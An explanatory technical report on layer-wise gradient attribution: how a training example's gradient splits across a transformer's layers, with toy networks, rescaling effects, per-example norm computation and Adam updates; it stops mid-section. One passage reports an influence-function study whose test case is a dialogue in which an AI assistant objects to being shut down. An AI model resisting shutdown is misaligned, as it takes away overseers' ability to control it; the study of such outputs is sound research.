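# Layer-wise gradient attribution: how one training example's effect is distributed across a network's depth

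## What a training example changes in a network

Layer-wise gradient attribution measures how much of one training example's effect on a neural network falls on each layer. It starts from the gradient that the example produces during training, splits that gradient by layer, and reduces each piece to a number. The resulting list, ordered from the network's input to its output, is called a depth profile. Researchers use depth profiles mostly with language models, to find out which documents influenced an answer or which part of the model a passage or fact affected. They can choose among several quantities to calculate for each layer, and the resulting profiles often differ.

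### Weights, loss and one step of training

A neural network is a function with a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights, arranged in a series of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers from the layer below, combines them using its own weights, usually applies a simple nonlinear function, and passes the result upwards. A layer's outputs for a particular input are called its activations. These are computed anew for each input, while the weights change only during training.

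A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, it outputs the probability of each token in its vocabulary being next. A training example is a stretch of text, and the loss measures how badly the model predicted it. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) writes the loss on a sequence as a sum over its tokens, with each token contributing the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it. This contribution rises from zero for a token given a probability of 1 to about 6.9 for a token given a probability of one in a thousand.

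The per-example gradient is the derivative of this loss with respect to the network's weights. It has one entry for each weight, and the entry is the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight grew slightly while all the others stayed put. Gradient descent moves every weight a little way in the opposite direction:

θ′ = θ − η g

Here θ is all the weights before the step, θ′ is the weights after it, g is the gradient and η is the learning rate. Backpropagation, the standard way of computing g, applies the chain rule backwards from the output. At each layer it computes the derivative of the loss with respect to that layer's output, called the error signal, and combines it with the layer's input to get the gradient for the layer's weights.

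Actual training differs from this formula because a step normally uses a batch of examples, so one example contributes only part of the change in the weights. Most optimisers also rescale the gradient before applying it. Adam, a common choice, keeps running averages of the gradient and of its square and uses them to set a separate learning rate for each weight, as *Universal Approximation Theorem for a Single-Layer Transformer* (2025) explains. The optimiser's change to the weights is called the update, and it equals the gradient times a step size only in plain gradient descent.

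### The parts of a transformer

Most current language models are transformers. In *Deep learning for pedestrians*, Boué (2025) works out the gradient for each part of a transformer by hand, using the small version of OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2 as the reference case. This version is tiny by present standards, but it has all the parts that matter here.

Text enters through the token embeddings, a table with one row of 768 numbers for each of the 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary. A second, much smaller table has a row for each position in the text. The sum of a token's two rows is its starting vector in the residual stream, which runs through the whole network. Every later component takes its input from the stream and adds its output to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) introduced the picture of the stream as a communication channel between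 layers.

Twelve blocks of identical form then follow, each with different weights. If x is the stream on entering a block, the block computes

y = x + Attention(Norm(x))

z = y + MLP(Norm(y))

and hands z to the next block. Attention is the only step that moves information between positions. For each token it computes how strongly to weight that token and the ones before it, then takes a weighted average of vectors derived from them. The MLP block (for multilayer perceptron) treats each position separately: it expands the vector from 768 numbers to 3,072, applies a nonlinear function and contracts the result to 768 again. Norm is layer normalisation, which shifts and rescales each token's vector to mean zero and standard deviation one before applying a learned scale and offset. After the last block and one more normalisation, the output head turns each vector into a score for every token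 in the vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities.

Boué counts 7,087,872 weights in one block of GPT-2 small. Two thirds are in the MLP, 3,072 are in layer normalisation, and the rest are in attention. The token embeddings have 38.6 million weights, more than five blocks combined. Many models use the same table for the token embeddings and the output head, which is called weight tying. With weight tying, GPT-2 small has about 124 million weights in total.

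Different authors use "layer" to mean a whole block, only the attention or MLP part, or a single weight matrix. The same gradient gives a differently shaped profile under each definition.

### From one gradient to a depth profile

For GPT-2 small, then, the gradient for a single sentence is a vector of about 124 million numbers. Sorting the weights by layer cuts it into consecutive pieces:

g = (g₁, g₂, …, gₙ)

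where g₁ belongs to the layer nearest the input and gₙ to the layer nearest the output. The cut loses nothing. The squared length of the whole vector is the sum of the squared lengths of the pieces:

‖g‖² = ‖g₁‖² + ‖g₂‖² + … + ‖gₙ‖²

so ‖g₁‖, ‖g₂‖ and so on make up the simplest depth profile. The dot product of two gradients splits over layers in the same way. That fact underlies layer-by-layer versions of the influence score, an estimate of how much training on one example changes the model's loss or output on another.

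g₅ depends on the other layers as well as on layer 5. The error signal reaches layer 5 through every layer above it, and the input reaches it through every layer below, so changing a weight in layer 9 generally changes g₅ too. The network's design also forces some gradient entries to be zero. On the input side, a sentence with ten distinct tokens gives a nonzero gradient to only ten rows of the embedding table. Boué shows that the offsets added to the attention keys have a gradient of exactly zero for every possible example, because softmax cancels their effect. A low value in a depth profile can therefore reflect the architecture much more than the text.

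### Four questions about one step

Suppose a model trains for one step on the sentence "The capital of Velmora is Tarsk", in which both names are invented. Afterwards it gives "Tarsk" a higher probability when the prompt is "The capital of Velmora is". Someone who asks which layers learned the fact could mean any of these:

- How far did each layer's weights move?
- How much did that movement change the prediction?
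- How far did each layer's activations change?
- Where in the network is the fact stored?

A network small enough to work through by hand already pulls the first three apart. Let it have three layers with one weight each. The prompt enters as the number 1, the layers multiply it by 2, then by 1, then by 0.5, and the result, 1, is the model's score for "Tarsk". Let the loss be half the squared gap between this score and a target of 2. The derivatives for the three weights come to −0.5, −1 and −2, and a step of gradient descent with η = 0.1 gives:

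| Layer | Weight | Distance moved | Rise in score from this movement alone | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 → 2.05 | 0.05 | 0.025 | 2 → 2.05 |
| 2 | 1 → 1.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 2 → 2.26 |
| 3 | 0.5 → 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 1 → 1.58 |

Layer 3 moved four times as far as layer 1, but its movement raised the score sixteen times as much. When plain gradient descent takes small steps, the effect of a layer's movement on the example's own loss is proportional to the square of the layer's gradient, so effects always vary more between layers than movements do. The link between movement and effect is weaker under Adam, because its first step moves every weight by roughly the same distance whatever the size of its gradient. If each weight moves by 0.1, the layers all move equally, but their separate gains in score are 0.05, 0.10 and 0.20.

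The gains in the table add up to 0.525, but the score rose by 0.58. The remaining 0.055 or so comes from the weights changing together, and there is no natural way to assign it to one layer. It is small here because the step is small, but it may not stay small over thousands of steps.

Any claim about a change in prediction also has to specify the prompt, because the change can be quite different for prompts other than the training sentence, which is the only one the table covers. In the language models that Grosse and colleagues examined, a training sequence had a significant estimated influence only if the phrases related to the prompt came before the phrases related to the answer. By that finding, training on "Tarsk is the capital of Velmora" would have little effect on the prediction for "The capital of Velmora is", even if it changed the weights a lot.

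Representational change is the difference in a layer's activations on fixed inputs before and after training, and it can differ from the change in the layer's weights. Layer 2's activation rose by 0.26. With its weight frozen at 1, the activation would still have risen from 2 to 2.05 because its input changed. A layer's representations can therefore change even if its own weights don't. Training can also change weights without affecting the activations being measured. For example, a new embedding row for a token that occurs only in "Velmora" has no effect on activations for text that never mentions the place.

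The toy network is too small to show where a fact is stored, so we return to the full language model. The training step may have changed the output head most, but part of that change makes "Tarsk" more likely after "The capital of France is" as well as after the prompt about Velmora, so that part isn't knowledge of a capital. The specific link between the two names might depend on a smaller change in an MLP block halfway up the network. Recalling it would also depend on weights that the step hardly changed, such as attention weights that already carried a country's name forward to the end of a question about its capital. Where a fact is stored depends on which parts the trained model uses when it answers. Researchers investigate this by intervening in the model. In causal tracing, for instance, they corrupt the input and find which internal activations restore the correct answer, without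 using the training gradient.

### Other methods with the same name

Captum's *Algorithm Descriptions*, the documentation of a Facebook software library for interpreting models, defines "layer attribution" as the contribution of each neuron in a given layer to the model's output. This meaning is more common than the one used in this report. One of the library's methods multiplies a layer's activations by the derivative of the output with respect to them. Captum uses "primary attribution" for scoring the input features, such as an image's pixels or a prompt's tokens.

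Both of these methods take a trained model and one input and explain one output. For the prompt about Velmora, primary attribution might give the token "Velmora" a high score, and Captum's layer attribution would score each activation in, say, the sixth block. The scores would be the same whether the model had learned the fact from one sentence or from a thousand. Layer-wise gradient attribution of a training example instead takes derivatives with respect to the weights, and describes how learning from that example changes the model. It is easy to confuse with the other two methods because a single backward pass yields both kinds of derivative.

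In *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025) divide attribution methods by what they score: input features, training data, or model components such as neurons and layers. They argue that the three branches share most of their techniques and differ mainly in perspective. A depth profile belongs to both the data and component branches, since it divides one training example's effect among the model's components. Causal tracing belongs only to the component branch in their scheme, which is a good reason not to read a depth profile as showing where the network stores information.

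### What people want depth profiles for

The oldest practical aim is to trace a model's behaviour to its training data. Grosse and colleagues wanted to tell whether a model that gives a striking answer is repeating passages from its training data or generalising from them. One test case was a dialogue in which an AI assistant objects to being shut down. For a model with 810 million weights, the most influential training sequences only shared words with the dialogue, such as "continue" and "existing". For a model with 52 billion weights, the most influential sequence was a science fiction passage in which a ship's computer pleads with its crew to stay.

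Such searches require a gradient for every sequence in the training data. This takes about as much computation as the original training run, and the gradients are too large to keep many in memory. Restricting the calculation to some of the layers saves work, provided they are the right ones. Grosse and colleagues used only the MLP weights, partly because these make up most of a transformer and partly because earlier work by Meng and colleagues had located factual knowledge there. They accepted that they would probably miss some influence. The second reason is a finding about where facts are stored, which they used to decide where to measure influence. This is a sensible way to save computation, but the resulting scores cannot be evidence that facts enter through the MLP blocks, because the study measured influence only there.

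Depth profiles also interest people who want to change a model after training. A model may memorise a passage of private or copyrighted training text, meaning that it reproduces the passage word for word when given the beginning. If the passage's effect were confined to a few layers, engineers could alter only those layers. Knowledge editing, which changes selected weights so that the model gives a new answer to one factual question, also requires choosing where to edit. To change the model's answer about Velmora's capital, an editor would need a layer where a small change alters that answer but not the one about France. The layer that changed most when the model was first trained on the sentence about Velmora may be a poor choice.

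## How backpropagation divides one example's gradient among the layers

Backpropagation computes the gradient of a weight matrix as the outer product of the layer's input and its error signal. The gradient's size is the product of these two vectors' sizes, so a layer can have a large gradient because its input is large, its error signal is large, or both.

### One matrix and one input vector

Suppose a layer takes a vector x with d entries and computes z = xW, where the matrix W has d rows and p columns. The weight Wᵢⱼ affects only one output, zⱼ, and it does so by multiplying xᵢ. Raising the weight by a tiny amount therefore raises zⱼ by xᵢ times that amount. If δⱼ is the derivative of the loss with respect to zⱼ, the chain rule gives

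∂L/∂Wᵢⱼ = xᵢ δⱼ

The full gradient G is the table of all these products, which mathematicians call the outer product of x and δ. Its squared norm is the sum of the squares of its entries, and the sum factorises:

‖G‖² = Σᵢⱼ xᵢ² δⱼ² = (Σᵢ xᵢ²)(Σⱼ δⱼ²) = ‖x‖² ‖δ‖²

The error signal starts at the output. In a language model, as Katz, Belinkov and colleagues explain in *Backward Lens* (2024), it has one entry for each token in the vocabulary. The entry is the probability the model gave that token, minus 1 if the token is the correct one. If the correct next token is "Tarsk" and the model gave it a probability of 0.01, its entry is −0.99, and the other entries are positive and add up to 0.99. To get the error signal one layer down, backpropagation multiplies by the transpose of the weight matrix and then by the slope of any nonlinear function in between. Both steps are linear in the error signal,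 so an output signal ten times smaller would make every layer's gradient ten times smaller and leave the layers' shares unchanged. Normalisation and residual connections also alter the signal on its way down.

The same two vectors determine how a training step changes the weights. Katz and colleagues looked at the two matrices of an MLP block during an edit that taught a model to answer "Paris" to the prompt "Lionel Messi plays for". Each column of the first matrix's gradient is a multiple of the block's input, so the step adds or subtracts copies of that input. When they translated these inputs into vocabulary, one block's input came out as "team". The second matrix's gradient consists of copies of the error signal, and the step moves the block's output towards the embedding of "Paris". They call the mechanism "imprint and shift". Their derivation leaves out layer normalisation, so it describes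 a real transformer only approximately.

### A sequence of tokens

A language model applies the same matrix at every position in the text, so the gradient is a sum with one outer product for each of the T tokens:

G = x₁ᵀδ₁ + x₂ᵀδ₂ + … + x_Tᵀδ_T

The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions among its rows. An outer product has rank 1 because all its rows are multiples of one vector. Katz and colleagues use this to prove that the gradient, a sum of T outer products for an example of T tokens, has rank at most T. The first MLP matrix in a block of GPT-2 small is 768 by 3,072, so its gradient could have rank up to 768, but a ten-token sentence produces a gradient of rank at most 10. The ten inputs and ten error signals that determine this gradient contain 38,400 numbers in total, while the full gradient contains 2.36 million.

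The norm no longer factorises, because the tokens' contributions interact:

‖G‖² = Σₜ Σᵤ (xₜ·xᵤ)(δₜ·δᵤ)

where t and u each run over all the tokens. The terms with t = u are the squared norms of the separate contributions. The rest can be positive or negative. Take two tokens with the same input vector, each contributing an outer product of norm 1. If their error signals are equal, ‖G‖² is 4. If the error signals are perpendicular it is 2, and if they are opposite it is 0: the two tokens pull the layer in opposite directions and the text as a whole leaves it where it was. Tokens with perpendicular inputs don't interact at all, whatever their error signals. Both kinds of vector change from layer to layer, so the amount of reinforcement can change too, and the profile of a passage needn't resemble the profiles of its separate tokens.

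*Per-example Gradients* (Roulet and Agarwala, 2025) points out that attention in a transformer carries error signals between positions during the backward pass, so the term for one token is not just what the model learned from predicting the word at that position. In the sentence "The capital of Velmora is Tarsk", the error signal at "Velmora" in a middle block includes part of the loss on "Tarsk", two words later.

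Attention also makes the gradient in the last MLP block differ from those in lower blocks. In knowledge editing, the loss usually counts only the prediction at the end of the prompt. No attention step follows the last MLP block, so only the final position has an error signal there, and Katz and colleagues show that the gradient has rank 1. In lower blocks, attention has spread the error signal to earlier positions, so the rank can be as high as T, the number of token positions. This happens whatever the prompt is about.

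### The same function with different weights

A network with one weight per layer shows how the inputs and error signals shape a depth profile. Let y = w₃·w₂·w₁·x, with x = 1, weights (2, 0.5, 1), a target of 2 and a loss of half the squared error. The output is 1, so its error signal is 1 − 2 = −1.

| Layer | Weight | Input | Error signal | Gradient | Share of squared norm | Weight × gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
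| 1 | 2 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 5% | −1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | −1 | −2 | 76% | −1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 19% | −1 |

Layer 2 has the largest gradient because layer 1 doubled the input to layer 2. Layer 1 has the smallest because layer 2 halved the error signal before it reached layer 1. A layer's own weight doesn't directly affect its input or the error signal it receives. But the layer with the smallest weight has the largest gradient because the product of all the weights is fixed, so the smaller one weight is, the larger the product of the others must be.

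If all three weights are 1, the network still returns y = x for every x, so no test of its outputs could distinguish the two versions. But every layer now has an input of 1 and an error signal of −1, so every gradient is −1 and each layer has a third of the squared norm. The three-weight network in the previous section, with weights 2, 1 and 0.5, also computes y = x, but its layer 3 had 76% of the squared norm.

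A depth profile therefore depends on how a function is written in weights as well as on the function itself. The profile correctly describes what gradient descent will do next to one particular set of weights, and the versions learn differently. With a learning rate of 0.1, one step takes the output from 1 to 1.58 in the version in the table, but only to 1.33 when all the weights are 1. However, the profile alone can't support a claim about the function, such as that layer 2 mainly handles this kind of input.

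The last column of the table is the same in all three versions. Multiplying one weight by some factor and dividing another by it to compensate also divides the first weight's gradient by that factor, so weight times gradient doesn't change. For small changes, this product measures the effect on the loss of increasing the weight by a given percentage. In this example, the product is also the same for every layer, so it can't distinguish between them. In larger ReLU networks without offsets, doubling any one layer's weights doubles the output, so the sum of weight times gradient over a layer is the same for every layer. The individual products within a layer do differ, though, and a norm computed from them can vary with depth.

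### Rescaling in ReLU networks and transformers

ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero, so multiplying its input by a positive number α multiplies its output by α. *Scale-Invariant Empirical-Bayes Laplace Approximation for ReLU Networks* (2026) explains that, as a result, a network computes exactly the same function if a hidden unit's incoming weights and offset are multiplied by α and its outgoing weights are divided by α. Each hidden unit has its own α, so a network with ten thousand hidden units has ten thousand scale factors that can change without affecting its outputs.

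The effect on the gradient follows from the outer product. *Path-Normalized Optimization of Recurrent Neural Networks with ReLU Activations* (2016) shows that the rescaling multiplies a unit's activation by a factor α and divides its error signal by α. The incoming weights have the same inputs but a weaker error signal, so their gradient is divided by α. The outgoing weights have a stronger input and the same error signal, so their gradient is multiplied by α. With α = 10, the unit's contribution to the squared gradient norm of the layer above rises a hundredfold.

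*Same Function, Different Trajectory* (Kim, 2026) lists the pairs of matrices in a transformer that allow the same exchange. Attention scores depend on the query and key matrices only through their product, so doubling one matrix and halving the other leaves the scores unchanged. The value and output matrices form another pair. In the MLP block, the exchange is exact if the nonlinear function is ReLU. It is also exact for two of the three matrices in SwiGLU, a gated design common in recent models. It is not exact if the block uses GELU, the smoother function in GPT-2.

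Rescaling can change even a profile with one number per block, although both matrices of each pair belong to the same block. If the squared gradient norms of the two matrices are a and b, rescaling by c changes their total from a + b to ac² + b/c², which can't fall below 2√(ab) but has no upper limit. Kim (2026), in *Same Function, Different Gradients*, proves that, as long as none of the gradients is zero, rescaling can put a model's attention heads into any order of gradient norm without changing any prediction. Every block has its own pairs, so the argument also covers the order of blocks.

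Kim rescaled ELECTRA, a text classifier, without changing its predictions, then used gradient norms to choose 22 attention heads to remove from each version. The two choices differed in four heads. Afterwards, one version classified the sentiment of film reviews with 94.84% accuracy and the other with 50.92%, about as good as guessing. This was the largest gap in 14 such tests, and the rescaling was deliberate. But across 66 comparisons of attention heads, typically only one of the three heads with the highest gradient norms remained in the top three after rescaling.

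The effect on models that nobody has tampered with is less clear. In eight public models, Kim found that equalising the norms of paired matrices took scaling factors between 0.837 and 1.077. Because a matrix's gradient scales inversely with the matrix, the most extreme factor would change its gradient norm by about 20%. That could reverse the ranking of two layers with similar gradient norms, but it couldn't produce the fourfold differences in the table above. Compression software can create larger imbalances, because some programs shift scale between adjacent matrices to make the weights easier to store with fewer bits. The compressed model's profile could then look quite different from the original's.

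Training may favour some of the weight settings that compute the same function over others. Arditi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the identity*, trained a network with two weights on noisy examples of y = x. Every pair of weights whose product is 1 has the same expected loss. Yet stochastic gradient descent (gradient descent on small random batches) kept drifting along these solutions until both weights were 1 or both were −1, where the expected squared norm of the gradient is smallest. This may help explain why the public models were close to balanced. In larger linear networks with more noise on some outputs than others, however, training settled on layers with unequal scales.

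The imbalance also has lasting effects on training. In *Same Function, Different Trajectory*, Kim resumed training a model with 124 million weights from a rescaled checkpoint. Rescaling barely changed the validation loss at the restart, but the final perplexity (the exponential of the average loss per token) was 3.78 points worse than without it. Adam does not remove the problem, because it moves a weight by the same distance whether or not the weight has been rescaled, and a weight made ten times as large would have to move ten times as far for the two models to stay equivalent.

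A researcher who wants comparable profiles can first rescale each pair so that its two matrices have equal norms. Exactly one positive scaling of each pair does this, and in the three-weight network it sets all the weights to 1. This balancing made the original and rescaled models give the same decisions in all of Kim's tests. However, it is a convention for comparing models, and the balanced profile is no more a property of the function than the other profiles are.

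### Computing the norms for a whole batch

Ordinary training code processes a batch of examples together and returns only the sum or average of their gradients. Running the examples one at a time would produce separate gradients but lose the speed of batching. Storing a separate gradient for every example in a batch of 64 would take about 32 gigabytes for GPT-2 small, at four bytes per number. But Roulet and Agarwala note that the calculation keeps the examples separate until the final sum for each weight matrix. Before that sum, the computer already has every example's layer inputs and error signals.

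*Efficient Per-Example Gradient Computations* (Goodfellow, 2015) uses this for networks in which each example is a single vector. The method records each layer's inputs and error signals during one ordinary backward pass. For each example and layer, it multiplies the sum of the squared inputs by the sum of the squared error signals, which gives ‖G‖² without forming the weight gradient G. With m examples and n layers of width p, this adds on the order of mnp operations, compared with mnp² for a separate backward pass on each example. Goodfellow summed the squared norms over layers to get the norm of the whole gradient, which he wanted to use to sample examples with large gradients more often. The values for the individual layers also form a depth profile for each example.

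If the training loss is an average over B examples, every recorded error signal is B times too small. Gray, Tiwari and colleagues (2024) correct for this in *Normalization Layer Per-Example Gradients are Sufficient to Predict Gradient Noise Scale* by multiplying the squared norms by B². Without this correction, a profile would keep its shape, but profiles from batches of different sizes could not be compared.

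The extension to text came from work on differential privacy, which limits how much any one training example can affect the model. This kind of training caps the norm of each example's gradient and adds noise, so it needs every example's gradient norm at every step. Li, Tramèr and colleagues (2021), in *Large Language Models Can Be Strong Differentially Private Learners*, compute the norm from the double sum over tokens. For each layer, they make one table of the dot products between all pairs of inputs and another for all pairs of error signals, multiply the tables entry by entry and sum the result. They call the method ghost clipping because it works without computing each example's gradient. It helps most with the token embeddings, whose gradients for ten examples take up about 1.5 gigabytes in GPT-2 small.

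The tables grow with the square of the text's length, so the method isn't always more efficient. *Differentially Private Optimization on Large Model at Small Cost* (2022) gives exact formulas for the computing resources needed for ghost clipping and for directly forming each example's gradient one layer at a time. *Efficient DP-SGD for LLMs with Randomized Clipping* (Ullah, Aketi and colleagues, 2026) adds a method that estimates the norm. The table lists the requirements for a batch of B texts, each T tokens long, and a d-by-p matrix. The last column applies the memory formula to an MLP matrix of GPT-2 small and one text of 1,024 tokens.

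| Method | Operations | Numbers in memory | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form the gradient, one layer at a time | 2BTpd | Bpd | 2.36 million |
| Ghost clipping | 2BT²(p + d) | 2BT² | 2.10 million |
| Randomised estimate | on the order of BTk(p + d) | BkT + pk | 0.13 million (k = 32) |

For this matrix, ghost clipping uses less memory than the direct method for texts up to 1,086 tokens long, but it is faster only up to 614 tokens. For a text of 100,000 tokens, which current models can handle, the two tables would hold 20 billion numbers for each matrix. *Zero redundancy distributed learning with differential privacy* (2023) describes a mixed method that uses the more efficient of the two at each layer. Both methods give the same norm, so switching between them doesn't distort the profile.

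The randomised method multiplies the error signals by a random matrix with k columns before combining them with the inputs. The result has far fewer entries than the gradient but the same squared norm on average. Ullah and colleagues used k of about 32 and report memory savings of up to 40% for the largest linear layer of a Llama model with a billion weights. Errors in the estimated norm matter more for a depth profile than for privacy, where they mainly require adding a little more noise. With k = 32, the standard error of a layer's squared norm can reach 25% of its value, so small differences between layers in a single profile could be due to chance. Averaging over many examples would reduce this error.

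Forming the per-example gradients directly takes less computation and memory than is often assumed. Gray and colleagues form them as an intermediate step in the normal calculation of a layer's gradient, then take their norms before summing over the batch. The number of extra operations doesn't depend on the length of the text, although moving the larger intermediate results in and out of memory can be slow for short texts in large models. They recorded the norms for all layers of a language model with 111 million weights during training. Roulet and Agarwala point out that once a text has more tokens than a layer has outputs, the layer's per-example gradients take less memory than the inputs that training must store anyway. In a test on a transformer with 1.2 billion weights, an optimiser that used per-example gradients had almost the same peak memory as Adam.

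All these methods assume that each weight belongs to one layer. Weight tying breaks the assumption, as El Mais, Chehab and colleagues (2026) show in *Is Weight Tying Still Beneficial for Decoder-Only LLMs in Private Settings*. The shared table has one gradient from its use as the token embeddings, g_in, and another from its use as the output head, g_out. Its squared norm is

‖g_in + g_out‖² = ‖g_in‖² + ‖g_out‖² + 2 g_in·g_out

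El Mais and colleagues know of no way to compute the last term without forming the gradients, but the approach behind ghost clipping seems to provide one. For each pair of positions t and u, it would multiply the output error signal at u for the token at t by the dot product of the embedding's error signal at t and the output head's input at u. The sum of these products over all pairs is g_in·g_out. A depth profile can still show g_in at the bottom and g_out at the top, but their squared norms don't add up to the squared norm of the shared table's gradient.

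## Measuring the size of each layer's change

A depth profile reduces each layer's gradient, a matrix with up to millions of entries, to a single number. Most researchers use a norm, which measures the gradient's overall size. Other measures describe how many directions the gradient covers, how far the optimiser moves the weights, or how large that movement is relative to the weights. Two measures can rank the same layers in opposite orders.

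### Norms and effective rank

The profiles in the earlier sections used the Euclidean norm ‖G‖. A small step of plain gradient descent moves a layer by η‖G‖ and lowers the example's own loss by about η‖G‖². However, the norm doesn't show whether the change is concentrated in a few weights or spread across all of them.

Dividing ‖G‖ by the square root of the number of weights gives the root mean square of the entries, which is their typical size. The largest absolute entry identifies the weight the loss is most sensitive to. It is useful for finding individual weights that matter for a memorised passage, but it summarises a layer poorly because it ignores all the other weights.

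Two further measures use the singular value decomposition, which writes any matrix as a sum of outer products:

G = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

The vectors u₁, u₂ and so on have length 1 and are perpendicular to each other, and so are the vectors v₁, v₂ and so on. Each singular value σ gives the strength of one of these components. The nuclear norm is the sum of the singular values, whereas the Euclidean norm is the square root of the sum of their squares. For the effective rank, each singular value is first divided by the nuclear norm to give a share p, and then

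effective rank = exp(−Σ pₖ ln pₖ)

Three equal singular values give an effective rank of 3, while singular values of 3 and 1 give about 1.75. The ordinary rank counts every nonzero singular value, however small, so in practice it depends on the cutoff below which the researcher treats a value as zero. In *GRADE*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2026) got a rank of 269 with a cutoff of 10⁻⁴ and 299 with 10⁻⁵.

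The norm and the effective rank can order two matrices differently, even when both are two-by-two. This happens, for example, when every entry of A is 2.5 and B has 3s on its diagonal and 0s elsewhere.

| Measure | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Euclidean norm | 5 | 4.24 |
| Root mean square per weight | 2.5 | 2.12 |
| Largest absolute entry | 2.5 | 3 |
| Nuclear norm | 5 | 6 |
| Effective rank | 1 | 2 |

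One token with the input (1, 1) and the error signal (2.5, 2.5) would produce A, while B would need at least two tokens. If A and B were the gradients of two layers, plain gradient descent would change the layer with gradient A more, and that change would reduce the loss more. Yet the layer with gradient B scores higher on three of the five measures.

The nuclear norm combines size and spread. For a matrix of rank r it lies between ‖G‖ and √r‖G‖, so a high value can mean a large gradient or one that covers many directions. Effective rank doesn't depend on size, so dividing B by a thousand would leave it at 2. The two measures therefore work best together. *MI-Distillation* (2026) uses the nuclear norm to measure the gradient's magnitude and the effective rank to measure its concentration.

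### Layers with more weights

If the gradient entries in two layers are equally large, the gradient of a layer with four times as many weights has twice the Euclidean norm. In GPT-2 small, the first MLP matrix of a block has 2.36 million weights and the attention output matrix has 590,000. With equally large entries, the MLP matrix would therefore look twice as affected when measured by the norm, but the root mean square per weight would be the same for both.

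The root mean square removes this effect of layer size, which makes it better for comparing typical weights. The Euclidean norm is the better measure of a layer's total effect because many weights can have a larger combined effect than a few. In this example, a small gradient descent step would reduce the loss four times as much through the MLP matrix.

Averaging over weights can also understate a change that is concentrated in a few of them. Without weight tying, a sentence with ten distinct tokens would change only ten rows of GPT-2 small's token embedding table, and the root mean square change over the whole table would be 71 times smaller than over those ten rows.

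### Updates relative to the weights

A change of 0.1 is large for a weight of 0.5 but small for a weight of 20. Dividing the norm of a layer's update by the norm of its weights gives the layer's relative change, which can vary greatly between layers. *Large Batch Training of Convolutional Networks* (2017) reports that, in an image classifier at the start of training, the ratio of weight norm to gradient norm was 5.76 for the first convolutional layer and 1,345 for the last fully connected layer. With the same learning rate for both, the relative change from a gradient descent step would be about 233 times as large in the first layer as in the last.

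The 2017 paper's solution, layer-wise adaptive rate scaling, gives each layer its own learning rate. In the simplified form in *Navigating LLM Valley* (2026), the method multiplies each layer's update by the ratio of the layer's weight norm to the update's norm. Every layer then moves by the same fraction of its weight norm, whatever the training example, so a profile of relative updates would be flat and reflect only the optimiser's scaling.

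The rescaling described in the previous section also changes relative updates. Under plain gradient descent, making a matrix ten times as large makes its relative update a hundred times smaller, because its gradient shrinks tenfold while its weights grow tenfold. The ratio is undefined for a matrix whose weights are all zero.

### Updates after Adam's rescaling

If m is Adam's running average of past gradients and v is that of their squares, the update for each weight is, apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero,

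update = −η m / √v

*Adam* (2014) points out that multiplying all the gradients by a constant leaves this update unchanged, because m and √v grow by the same factor. The learning rate therefore largely determines how far a weight moves.

On the first step there are no earlier gradients. Adam's standard correction for this makes m equal g and v equal g², so the update is minus the learning rate times the sign of the gradient. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) derives this result and notes that the norm of this sign vector is the square root of its number of nonzero entries. With a learning rate of 0.001 and no zero gradients, the first step would move GPT-2 small's first MLP matrix by 1.54, its attention output matrix by 0.77 and the scale weights of a layer normalisation by 0.028. These distances differ only because the layers have different numbers of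 weights, and they don't depend on the text. The 2026 paper uses sign vectors only to compare directions, where their length doesn't matter.

Adam's updates also depend on earlier gradients. Suppose gradients are typically about 0.01 in one layer and 1 in another, and a new example has gradients of 0.02 and 0.5. The raw gradient is 25 times larger in the second layer, but after Adam divides by √v, which tracks the typical gradient size, the example's contribution is four times larger in the first. Adam can also change a layer where the example's gradient is zero, because m, the running average of gradients, still includes those from earlier examples.

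Calculating the Adam update for a single example therefore requires choosing a training history. *LESS* (Xia, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) took m and v from a short warm-up run, typically on a random 5% of the data, and then calculated the update that each candidate example would produce. With Adam's usual settings, a weight that has had no gradient for a long time can move by about three times the learning rate when one arrives, so the embedding of a rare word, such as the new name "Velmora", could move further than the weights that every sentence uses.

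### The three-weight network under each measure

The network from the previous section with weights 2, 0.5 and 1 had gradients of −0.5, −2 and −1. Each layer has only one weight, so the Euclidean norm, root mean square, largest absolute entry and nuclear norm of its gradient are all equal. The table gives each layer's share of the total for each measure.

| Measure | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
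|---|---|---|---|
| Any of the four gradient measures above | 14% | 57% | 29% |
| Squared gradient norm | 5% | 76% | 19% |
| Effective rank | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Gradient divided by weight | 5% | 76% | 19% |
| Distance moved in Adam's first step | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Adam's first step divided by weight | 14% | 57% | 29% |
| First-order loss reduction, gradient descent | 5% | 76% | 19% |
| First-order loss reduction, Adam's first step | 14% | 57% | 29% |

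The first-order loss reduction is the distance a weight moves times the size of its gradient. With a learning rate of 0.1, Adam moves all three weights by 0.1, and the estimated reductions are 0.05, 0.2 and 0.1. Equal steps can serve as a control, because any difference in effect then comes from something other than the distance moved. The estimates add up to 0.35, but the loss falls by 0.31 because the gradients change during the step.

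Some rows match only because weight times gradient is the same for every layer in this network. In a language model, dividing by the weight norm would generally give a different profile from squaring the gradient norm.

### Answers with and without reasoning steps

*What Happened in LLM Layers when Trained for Fast vs. Slow Thinking* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2024) compared the gradients from training on bare answers ("fast thinking") with those from training on worked solutions that lead to the answer, known as chains of thought ("slow thinking"). Li, Li and Zhou studied five base models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, with 1.5 to 9 billion weights, and an instruction-tuned version of each. These models are now old, but the study set the pattern for later work. For each task, the researchers sampled 500 examples, averaged the loss over the response tokens, and took the nuclear norm of the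 gradient for the query, key, value and output matrices in each layer.

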